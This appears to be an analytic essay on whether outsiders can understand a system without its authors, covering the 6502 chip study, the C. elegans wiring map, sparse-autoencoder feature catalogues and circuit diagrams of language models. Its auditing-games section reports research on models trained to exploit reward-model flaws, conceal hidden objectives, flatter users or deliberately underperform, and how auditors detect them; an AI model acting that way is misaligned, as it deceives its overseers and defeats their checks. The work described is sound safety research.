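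Sejnowski's best point is that a chip's software is separate from its hardware, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". Donkey Kong's instructions are stored in the game's memory, not in the processor, so no transistor in the processor could have been specific to the game. A brain stores what it has learned in its own connections, so some part of it might be specific to one skill. The study therefore shows that these methods can wrongly identify a part as specific to one task, but not that they are wrong every time they identify such a part in a brain.

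### How much more did people recover later?

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study lacked "a prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles", not data. Attempts to recover more of a chip's organisation fit this argument well, because each added knowledge that the wiring diagram did not contain.

In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording had already used wiring and position to sort transistors into types that a chip designer would recognise. They had chosen a region whose structure they knew, and they needed the schematics to identify the types. They later included this grouping method in the microprocessor study, where they called its results "superficially impressive".

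In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) used the same simulation to change the state of one transistor at a time and record which others changed within half a tick of the chip's clock. They then trained a neural network on half of the transistors to recognise cause and effect from ordinary activity alone, and tested it on the other half. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more real links with fewer false alarms. The trained network averaged 0.48 on Donkey Kong, while none of the standard methods averaged more than 0.13. It did about as well on the other two games, on which it had not been trained.

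This is an improvement, but the network had learned from thousands of examples that people had already solved by experiment. It also found links between transistors, not larger parts such as adders. The experiments gave another reason not to rely on a wiring diagram. One transistor affected a large part of the chip at one moment and hardly anything at another, although its connections had not changed.

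AI agents have recently done much better on other chips. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the physical layout of a small chip with all the internal names removed. The chip calculated softmax, a standard step in neural networks that turns scores into proportions. In under ten minutes, the agent worked out the wiring, noticed and corrected a mistake in its work, and identified the parts that found the largest score, added up exponentials and scaled the results. It then wrote a new description of the chip that matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

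The softmax chip has about 1,900 gates, and a gate usually takes several transistors, so it probably has more transistors than the 6502, though it does only one job. The agent evidently recovered a good part of how the chip works without help from its designers. This counts against the strong form of Naur's claim, at least for a system's internal workings. But the agent already knew a lot. It could recognise the standard gates, and softmax is a very common calculation.

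In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) writes that an engineer who traces a radio's parts and draws its circuit has understood the radio, whereas a biologist would cut a component out of each of a hundred radios and listen for a buzz. The drawing is enough for the engineer because she already knows how radios work.

Zhou and colleagues would not accept the softmax task into their benchmark, because an agent could pass it by copying the netlist. Their tasks require something that the diagram doesn't contain, and copying must score zero. In one task, agents received a chip's specification and a netlist with eight faults. DeepSeek-flash repaired all eight in 24 of 34 valid runs. Jonas and Kording mention the ability to fix a broken system as one possible sign of understanding it. By that standard the agent did well, though it had the specification to show what the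 chip should do.

Even passing such a task doesn't necessarily show that an agent understood the chip's wiring. In another test, agents had to expose a chip's faults instead of repairing them. After Zhou and colleagues reworded the instructions, GPT-6.1-sol spent 2 percent of its actions studying the netlist, down from 33 percent. It wrote its own model from the specification and compared that model with the chip in simulation. It passed three of five valid runs with the new instructions and six of nine with the old ones, which is no clear difference.

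### A worm that nobody designed

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their wiring in 1986. The map had gaps, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes later work to fill them. It says such maps are probably necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for understanding a nervous system.

Researchers have used the map to explain how particular circuits turn sensations into movement, and to suggest what individual neurons do. It has been much less useful for predicting how signals travel through the whole network. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated one neuron at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons in the heads of 113 worms and found a reliable signal in 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent.

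Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to pass on a signal, as the map would suggest, but many directly connected pairs passed on no signal that Randi and colleagues could detect. When they simulated the whole network from its wiring, the predicted response strengths fitted the measurements worse than guessing the average response for every pair would have. They then adjusted the strength of each connection, and whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron, to fit the data. This improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

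The wiring predicted the responses poorly partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without any wired connection. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing, and the worms were immobilised and came from an unusually inactive strain, so the wiring may be a better predictor than these results suggest.

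Newer models combine the wiring with other data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons that control movement. Without any stimulus, the neurons for moving forward settled at higher activity than those for reversing, which suggests that the network favours forward movement. But *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* finds that the groups of neurons in a model based on wiring differ from those in the measured signals.

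The worm's case shows that a map of every connection can leave out much of what a system's behaviour depends on. It doesn't test either form of Naur's claim, because nobody ever had a theory of the worm's nervous system to write down.

### Networks that training made

A trained neural network has no such gaps. Its weights give the strength and sign of every connection, and researchers know exactly how each unit combines its inputs. They can also run the network as often as they like and change any part of it. In these respects it resembles the 6502 more than the worm. The main obstacle to understanding it is therefore something other than missing data, and the chip study shows that complete data may help very little.

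A neural network is more like a brain in one way, because what it has learned is in its weights. Some of its parts might therefore be specific to one task. But researchers can be misled about what a part does. Hu and colleagues point out that removing a part may show that the network's behaviour depends on it, but not what the part computes. When researchers disable some components of a language model, later components can partly make up for the loss.

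Jonas and Kording could have looked for an adder, but researchers studying AI models or brains also can't count on finding anything like one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that AI models often solve problems differently from people, and may use different shortcuts even when they do equally well. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises the same difficulty about brains. An engineer might be satisfied with testing a chip module by module, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has any.

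Suppose the council trains a network on twenty years of payslips and uses it instead of the payroll program. The network learns to round down the street cleaners' pay. Nobody specified that it should identify them by department number, and it may rely on their usual rates of pay instead, which gives the same answers on the old payslips. If so, when the council later hires park keepers at those rates, the network will round down their pay too.

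Naur's test still applies to part of this. A researcher who understands the network should be able to say what the relevant weights respond to in the world, predict what will happen to the park keepers, and stop the rounding without changing anyone else's pay. If Naur was right that this kind of judgement depends on seeing resemblances that nobody can reduce to criteria, the same is true when the system consists of weights instead of code.

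Her justifications would have to be different. A programmer could explain why the council preferred rounding to a separate deduction, but nobody decided that the network should use pay rates rather than department numbers. The researcher can say only that using the rates reduced the network's errors in training, much as a biologist explains what an organ is for without supposing that anyone designed it. The union settlement explains why the payslips looked as they did, which is a fact about the training data. People did choose that data, the network's overall design and the goal of its training, and as with any program, the council can lose their reasons if nobody writes them down.

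No team ever had a theory of a neural network's weights, so Naur's account of program death and revival does not apply to them, including his claim that nobody can revive a program from its documentation alone. His advice to start afresh does not help either, because training a new network gives nobody a theory of it.

The lack of an original theory makes the researchers' task easier in one way, because they don't have to match what somebody else once had in mind, but it also means nobody can correct them. If a newcomer guesses that the council rounds down the cleaners' pay because it once paid them in coins, the union can tell her she is wrong. A researcher with an equally neat but mistaken account of the network will find out only if a prediction she bases on it fails.

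## Can outsiders understand a neural network from a catalogue of its features?

If the council's payroll network starts rounding down the park keepers' pay, the staff won't learn why by reading its weights. A feature catalogue would help them more. It lists the things the network responds to, giving each feature a short label and some examples of the inputs that activate it. Researchers make such catalogues for language models, and anyone can browse some of them on the website Neuronpedia. A catalogue is the nearest thing to documentation for a network that never had a designer, and most people who read one will not have helped make it.

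### How researchers make a catalogue

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied a layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B that produces 2,304 numbers at a time, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. A single number often rises in response to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

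A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is another network, which researchers train to rewrite the activity as a mixture of a few active features from a long list, and then to rebuild the activity from that mixture. A few should be enough because, as *Position* (2025) points out, a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single text often contains very few. The standard version has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

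z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Here x is the activity and z holds the strength of each feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features stay off. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to get x̂, the rebuilt activity. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the loss small. The loss grows when x̂ differs from x and when the features are strongly active, and λ sets the balance between the two.

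Suppose the activity is just two numbers, (3, 4), and the catalogue has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An encoder might calculate their strengths like this:

- Feature 1: x₁ − x₂ = −1, which becomes 0.
- Feature 2: x₂ − 2x₁ = −2, which becomes 0.
- Feature 3: x₁ + x₂ − 2 = 5.

The decoder then gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect copy. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.5. Features 1 and 2 could also have produced (3, 4), with strengths of 3 and 4, but the loss would have been 0.7. Training therefore favors the description with one active feature. The calculation doesn't test whether the network uses that feature.

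Real catalogues are much bigger. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time, on 500 million words and word fragments. Nobody could label so many features by hand, so a language model usually does it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses this procedure:

1. Run the network on text from the web and record how strongly each passage activates the feature.
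2. Show a language model the passages with the strongest activations, along with others that activate the feature less, and mark the words where it is active. The model writes a label.
3. Give the label to another language model with 14 unmarked passages. Two are among the strongest, two come from a draw that favours strong activations, and ten are random.
4. Ask which of the 14 activate the feature, and score the label by how often the answers are right.

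A score of 80 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge who always answered "none" would usually be right about the ten random passages, which make up 71 percent of the total. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gave people a harder test, in which they read a label and two passages with similar meanings and had to pick the passage that activated the feature. With labels from the best method, they averaged 43.67 out of 50, compared with 25 for guessing, so good labels do tell outsiders something about a feature.

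### Checking every feature

Some researchers hoped to use such catalogues to check every feature of a model and rule out dangers, an approach they call enumerative safety. If a model had no feature for deceiving its users, for example, it could hardly be planning to deceive them. However, a model that can follow a crime novel needs some way to represent deception, so anyone who found a deception feature would also have to use circuit diagrams to learn what it affects.

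Enumerative safety needs a complete catalogue of features with reliable labels. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that strong versions of the assumptions behind this approach are probably false. Even if they are true, a checker can examine only the features that an autoencoder has found.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

No catalogue describes the part of the activity that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Shi and colleagues collected several measurements of this remainder. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, autoencoders accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activity of a middle layer, so as much as 35 percent was missing. For a layer of Gemma 2 9B, researchers fitted a formula in which d is the number of features in the catalogue:

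unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

The formula puts the unexplained share at 31 percent with 16,384 features and 22 percent with a million. That share never falls below 18.6 percent, however large the catalogue. Shi and colleagues warn that this limit extrapolates beyond the sizes anyone measured and may not apply to other methods.

The makers of a catalogue can recover some of what is missing by specialising in one kind of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes autoencoders for clinical text that left smaller errors than Google's general-purpose ones. The general-purpose autoencoders' errors also contained more of the simple structure that a catalogue could have included.

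The share of variance that a catalogue misses is also a poor measure of how much the missing part matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split a model's activity for a concept into a small part, typically 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a large remainder. When they replaced the small part with that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the remainder had this effect in only 5 percent. A catalogue that reproduced the remainder perfectly could therefore miss the activity that drives the model's answers.

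Rare features are especially likely to be missing. Korznikov and colleagues invented 3,200 features, mixed about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the lists. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real networks, all four kinds explained about 71 percent of the variance. But three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best found 43 percent. Nearly all the features they found were common. This is a problem for enumerative safety, because a model might behave dangerously only rarely.

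### Do the labels fit?

A feature's label depends heavily on the passages that activate the feature most, and may not fit the rest. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this without using labels. They tried to pick the odd one out of five passages, four of which activated a feature to a similar degree. Across 56 features they were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With the strongest activations, they were right 78 percent of the time.

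The weakest activations were the hardest to understand, though the clearest features were still recognisable in them. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. If one in seven also scored that low in a catalogue of 73,728 features, more than 10,000 would mean little to a reader. These readers were interpretability researchers, who may be better at the task than most people.

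A label can also fit every example and still be wrong. If the payroll network has a feature for the street cleaners' rates of pay, a language model will probably label it "street cleaners", which will score perfectly on old payslips but fail on the park keepers'. *DECODE* (2026) notes a related problem, that a catalogue's examples do not test whether a label fits only those examples. It compares three labels for each feature, and scores each label in three ways, so that readers can see where the results differ.

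Korznikov and colleagues found a more basic reason to distrust the scores. They trained some autoencoders with certain parts fixed at, or kept close to, their random starting values. If the usual tests could tell whether an autoencoder had found a network's real features, these autoencoders should have scored badly.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
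| Labels that predict activation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Apparently, a language model can find a good description for a direction that is largely random. The description may be true of the texts that activate the feature, but it doesn't show that the network uses the feature. The partly random autoencoders are still worse than ordinary ones at some things. Shi and colleagues cite another study in which a version with random directions was markedly worse at controlling a model's behaviour through a few features.

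### Different catalogues of the same network

Training an autoencoder twice on the same data produces two different catalogues. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) made catalogues of 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that only 30 percent of the features were shared. They concluded that a catalogue is a useful way to divide up the model's activity but should not be treated as a full list of the features the model really uses.

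In the numerical example above, two descriptions matched the activity perfectly, and only the penalty favoured one of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers a simple case in which the activity varies along a single direction and the autoencoder limits the number of active features instead of penalising their strength. It proves that infinitely many autoencoders can then rebuild the activity perfectly, and that two of them may have no similar active features. In some of these autoencoders, two features largely cancel each other out, so switching off one causes a large error.

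Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They took a feature from one autoencoder's catalogue and counted how many of the other 95 catalogues had a feature within about 45 degrees of it, which is close in a space with so many dimensions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other catalogues, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

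The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels were more likely to mention fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them harmed the rebuilt activity and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activity each time, but the autoencoders seem to have divided that region into features differently.

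Gerasimov and colleagues found more stable features than Paulo and Belrose did, perhaps because they used a smaller network and a smaller catalogue. Shi and colleagues report that features in a catalogue of one size can break down into features from a catalogue of another size. A larger catalogue of the payroll network might replace "street cleaners" with separate features for day and night shifts, and neither version would be the correct one.

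Readers normally receive only one catalogue, so they can't tell which features would reappear in another training run. The makers could train several autoencoders and print beside each label how often the feature reappears.

### Choices the reader doesn't see

The makers also decide which layer to study, how many features to allow, which texts to use and which language model writes the labels. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how such choices affect label scores. It compared four kinds of score on two language models while changing the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels, and the labels' wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder.

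The random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation in one kind of score on the smaller model, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7 percent. Average scores hardly changed from draw to draw, but the ranking of individual features did. On three of the four scores, the ten best features from one draw were about as likely as randomly chosen features to be among the ten best from another.

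The labels stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot. A reader who only wants to know what a feature responds to may therefore lose little. But someone who uses the scores to decide which labels to trust, or which features to study, could end up with a different selection for no good reason. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist of choices that researchers should report. The makers know these choices and could easily write them down, so losing this knowledge supports only the weak form of Naur's claim.

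### Auditing games

The best test of a catalogue is whether people who didn't make it can use it to find out something true about the network. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access to the model then tried to discover the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

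That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much a feature catalogue contributed. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks through the training data for passages with a given meaning, had proved a good alternative to sparse autoencoders in the game. Searching the data means studying what the network was trained on rather than the network itself, a bit like reading the council's minutes instead of its payroll program.

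People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave it to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to finding the objective. However, the researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the agents may do worse on others.

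In *AuditBench*, a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

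The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time when it could use only ordinary conversation. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent without examining the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any type of model in the study.

The autoencoder's features did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when asked about specific laws. In one set of runs, the agent found this once in 16 attempts without the autoencoder and eight times with it, because it could use features about regulation and criticism of government to decide what to ask. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes out of 16.

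Another model wrote programs that passed the known tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder surfaced features about the format of programming competitions, which were a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool supplies relevant evidence but the agent doesn't use it well. Group B in Naur's compiler story made a similar mistake with its documentation.

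A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have followed up more of these clues. The autoencoder may also have lacked features for whatever the extra training added, because another company, Goodfire, seems to have trained it on the original Llama model. Simple methods aren't always enough, though. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game in which teams that could only question the models from outside couldn't identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

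### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that features from sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, including some that users had disguised with tricks known as jailbreaks. The simpler method was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's activity. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on requests they have already marked as harmful or harmless.

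The probe was almost perfect on both familiar and new kinds of request. The best single feature did worse. Combinations of five or more features nearly matched the probe on familiar requests but did less well on new jailbreaks. The team had expected the probe to do well on familiar requests and the features to do better on new ones, because they thought a detector based on a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

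Smith and colleagues did find the features useful for checking their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, and the team might never have noticed this with probes alone. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods found such accidental patterns equally well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers say that their early gains from autoencoders kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

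Because of these results and other groups' failures, the DeepMind team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still expected the autoencoders to be useful for exploring mysterious failures.

Marks replied that the experiment was not a fair test of whether autoencoders break activity down into understandable parts. He argued that even a perfect catalogue might not produce better detectors than a probe. This seems right, because someone can use a probe to find out whether a request is harmful without learning anything about how the network works, so comparing detectors is a poor test of understanding. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team answered that the team's conclusion rested on many results, and that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them.

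The two sides agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Marks accepted that autoencoders are a sophisticated way of grouping activity and are unlikely to reveal the network's true features, and that anyone who was counting on enumerative safety should now be much less hopeful. But he had never thought interpretability had to be complete or precise to be useful. The full title of *Position* likewise recommends using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, and a tool for discovery can be valuable even if it leaves things out.

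### What a reader can do with the catalogue

A catalogue helps most with one of Naur's three abilities, relating a system's parts to the world. When a feature has a good label, people can usually tell which of two texts will activate it, so they know roughly what it responds to, but they know less about what the network does with it.

The catalogue does little to help anyone justify the network. The catalogue's makers can explain why they chose a particular layer or number of features, but that justifies only the catalogue.

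The evidence on making changes is mixed. Marks and his colleagues describe a system that had learned to rely on gender in a task where it should not have. They used the features to remove this reliance, without examples that isolated gender from everything else. They read descriptions of the network's parts and used them to make a deliberate change, which comes close to Naur's third ability. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had first seemed.

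Most of these shortcomings are in the catalogue itself, so they affect its makers as well as outsiders. If an autoencoder misses a rare feature, its makers don't know about that feature either. The DeepMind researchers had trained their own autoencoders, so they can hardly have failed for lack of the makers' knowledge.

Makers may still know things that their readers don't, such as which labels have misled them before or which features only respond to formatting. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of their autoencoder too long and noisy for the agents, and had to develop several stages of filtering to make it usable. Another team that received the same autoencoder without the filters would have to repeat that work. The makers can pass on the filters and a list of misleading labels, but it is less clear whether they can pass on the kind of judgement Olah gained by studying unit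 4C447 for so long.

None of these studies compared makers with outsiders, so they do not show whether that judgement can be written down. A researcher could test this by asking a catalogue's makers and equally experienced outsiders to use it to find hidden behaviours in the same models. If the makers did better, she could give the outsiders everything the makers could write down and repeat the test with new behaviours. Any advantage the makers still had would be evidence for the strong form of Naur's claim.

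## Can a circuit diagram of a neural network be understood without its authors?

The council's staff might learn from a feature catalogue that their payroll network has a feature for the street cleaners' rates of pay, but not whether the network uses it when it rounds somebody's pay down. A circuit diagram has arrows from each feature to the features and outputs it influences. If the staff had a good diagram for a park keeper's payslip, they could follow the arrows from the rate of pay to the missing cents.

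The analysts who draw a neural network's circuit diagram build a theory of the network as they trace its circuits, and they face Naur's problem when they try to pass that theory on.

### How Anthropic draws a circuit

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic makes its circuit diagrams, which it calls attribution graphs. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information from one word to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each word. An attribution graph covers a single prompt and the next word that the model produces. The analysts make it as follows:

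1. They train a more readable substitute for the MLPs. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, and it predicts what the MLPs will produce from a small number of active features. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features.
2. They fit the substitute to the prompt. They add whatever the features failed to reproduce as "error nodes" and copy the model's attention unchanged. The substitute then gives exactly the model's output on this prompt.
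3. Software traces the influences. A feature's influence on another is its activity times the weight of the connection between them, so a feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.
4. Software prunes the graph by removing whatever has little influence on the output. Somebody has to decide how much to remove.
5. The analysts label the features, using texts that activate them and their connections to other features. This takes judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.
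6. They group features that play a similar role into one box, called a supernode. This takes the most judgement. No automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.
7. They test the graph by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in the original model. They choose how strongly to intervene and in which layers, then check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

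The finished graphs leave much unexplained. The best substitute for a small research model, before the analysts fitted it to a prompt, chose the same next word as the model on only 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph a completeness score, roughly the share of the influence on its important nodes that does not come from error nodes. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 87 percent, and the default version, with 55 nodes, scored 70 percent.

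Most readers will look at simplified diagrams, which are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull features, such as those that detect when a prompt is about arithmetic.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Haiku and got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that when a graph works, its main mechanisms can appear "to a trained eye" within ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear in one to two hours. Their skill at reading graphs is the part of their knowledge most likely to be tacit.

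### From Dallas to Austin

One of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised the answer. In their diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group called "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin".

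When the analysts suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels and groups before seeing these results, so they could not have adjusted the diagram to fit them.

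A stranger with only the diagram can learn the route from Dallas to Austin and could probably predict the answer "Sacramento". From the accompanying text she can learn several other things:

- The Dallas features also connect directly to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.
- One of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas. This makes no difference here but might in another prompt.
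- Another feature makes "Austin" less likely just when it is the likely next word, and the analysts are not sure why.

A reader can open the full graph online and see which features the researchers left out of the diagram's boxes. But she may have to guess why they left out a particular feature or which other groupings they tried. They describe some of the prompts on which the method failed, but they saw many more, and that experience probably helps them recognise a misleading graph. They could have written down much of this knowledge, so losing it would support only the weak form of Naur's claim.

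The analysts' own labels can also be wrong. When they studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59, they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found they had made "numerous mistakes" when labelling these features from examples alone. For instance, they had thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can list every sentence about Texas, so similar mistakes in the Dallas diagram would be harder to find, and an outsider reading it would be relying on the wrong labels.

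### What other groups found

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) introduced free software for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. By August, users of Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 graphs, according to *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by five organisations. Two of these organisations, EleutherAI and Goodfire, had written their own versions of the method. Researchers had also tried a Dallas prompt on Google's Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, and found both the step through Texas and the shortcut.

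Other people can learn to make these graphs, so the method would survive if the original analysts left. But the researchers who studied Gemma drew a new diagram of a different model, so their work doesn't show that outsiders can understand an existing diagram without its authors. Outsiders cannot repeat the interventions on Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. The groups weren't entirely independent either, since participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme led the work on the free software and Anthropic researchers helped write the joint report.

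*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Anthropic's case studies using a model's ordinary neurons instead of a transcoder's features, and reports similar results. This is reassuring because a mechanism found by two different methods is less likely to be an artifact of either.

Analyses of the same circuit sometimes differ. Goodfire re-examined a circuit that Hanna and colleagues had published for GPT-2. Given the words "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. Goodfire's graph contained features that responded only to narrow ranges of years, which the earlier analysis had not emphasised. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. The joint report suggests that the features are probably this narrow because of how transcoders represent a computation.

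### Can AI agents read somebody else's circuit?

No published study seems to have tested whether people who didn't help make a circuit diagram can use it to explain, predict or change the network. The closest experiments use AI instead of people.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tested whether a language model could group the features in a graph. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini a description of each feature and written instructions on what makes a useful group, then compared its groups with human-made ones for 15 graphs. For each group, a language model read a description and had to pick out, from ten texts, the five that activated the group's features. It was right about 82 percent of the time for both the human groups and GPT-5 mini's.

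Another test was to identify which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group. Scores were 81 percent for the model's groups and 67 percent for the groups made by humans. This comparison may favour the model, because it formed its groups from the same kind of description.

Patel and colleagues also tried 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, and GPT-5 mini made a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups features by fixed rules that anyone can inspect. At least for simple prompts, people can put enough of the skill of grouping into words for a machine to do it, which is some evidence against the strong form of Naur's claim.

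Explaining the parts of a circuit is harder. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small networks trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. These networks had designers, so Khan and colleagues could look up what each part was for. They told AI agents which parts mattered, gave them example inputs and outputs, and let them experiment.

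The best agent assigned 79 percent of the parts to the right one of five types, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common type. Another agent correctly described 83 percent of the overall tasks. The agents were worse at describing what individual parts did, and none averaged more than 0.59 out of 1. They usually made sensible guesses but often failed to test them properly. Still, they recovered a fair amount of the designers' intent without consulting them, though the average circuit had only two parts.

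Khan and colleagues then gave agents a circuit that another group had found in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. The circuit adds three numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of its ten parts.

Published circuits are a poor test of an AI agent's understanding if the agent has already read about them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the circuits from six earlier analyses without the published explanations. The agent's explanations often agreed with the published ones. But the model it ran on, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the parts of the best-known circuit from memory and say what each one did. The agent did not rely only on memory, though, because it did much worse when the researchers heavily scrambled the results of its experiments on that circuit.

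The agent also helped show that an existing label was doubtful. An earlier group had called one part of a small model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues tested the part on 150 examples of general text, the previous word or fragment received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The label may fit the original group's prompts better, but an outsider who relied on it for other text would often be wrong.

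### Many circuits for one behaviour

Different diagrams of the same network can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be broken into simpler steps in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

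The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They ran each circuit on its own and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in these circuits as simple logical steps. They found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one very simple behaviour.

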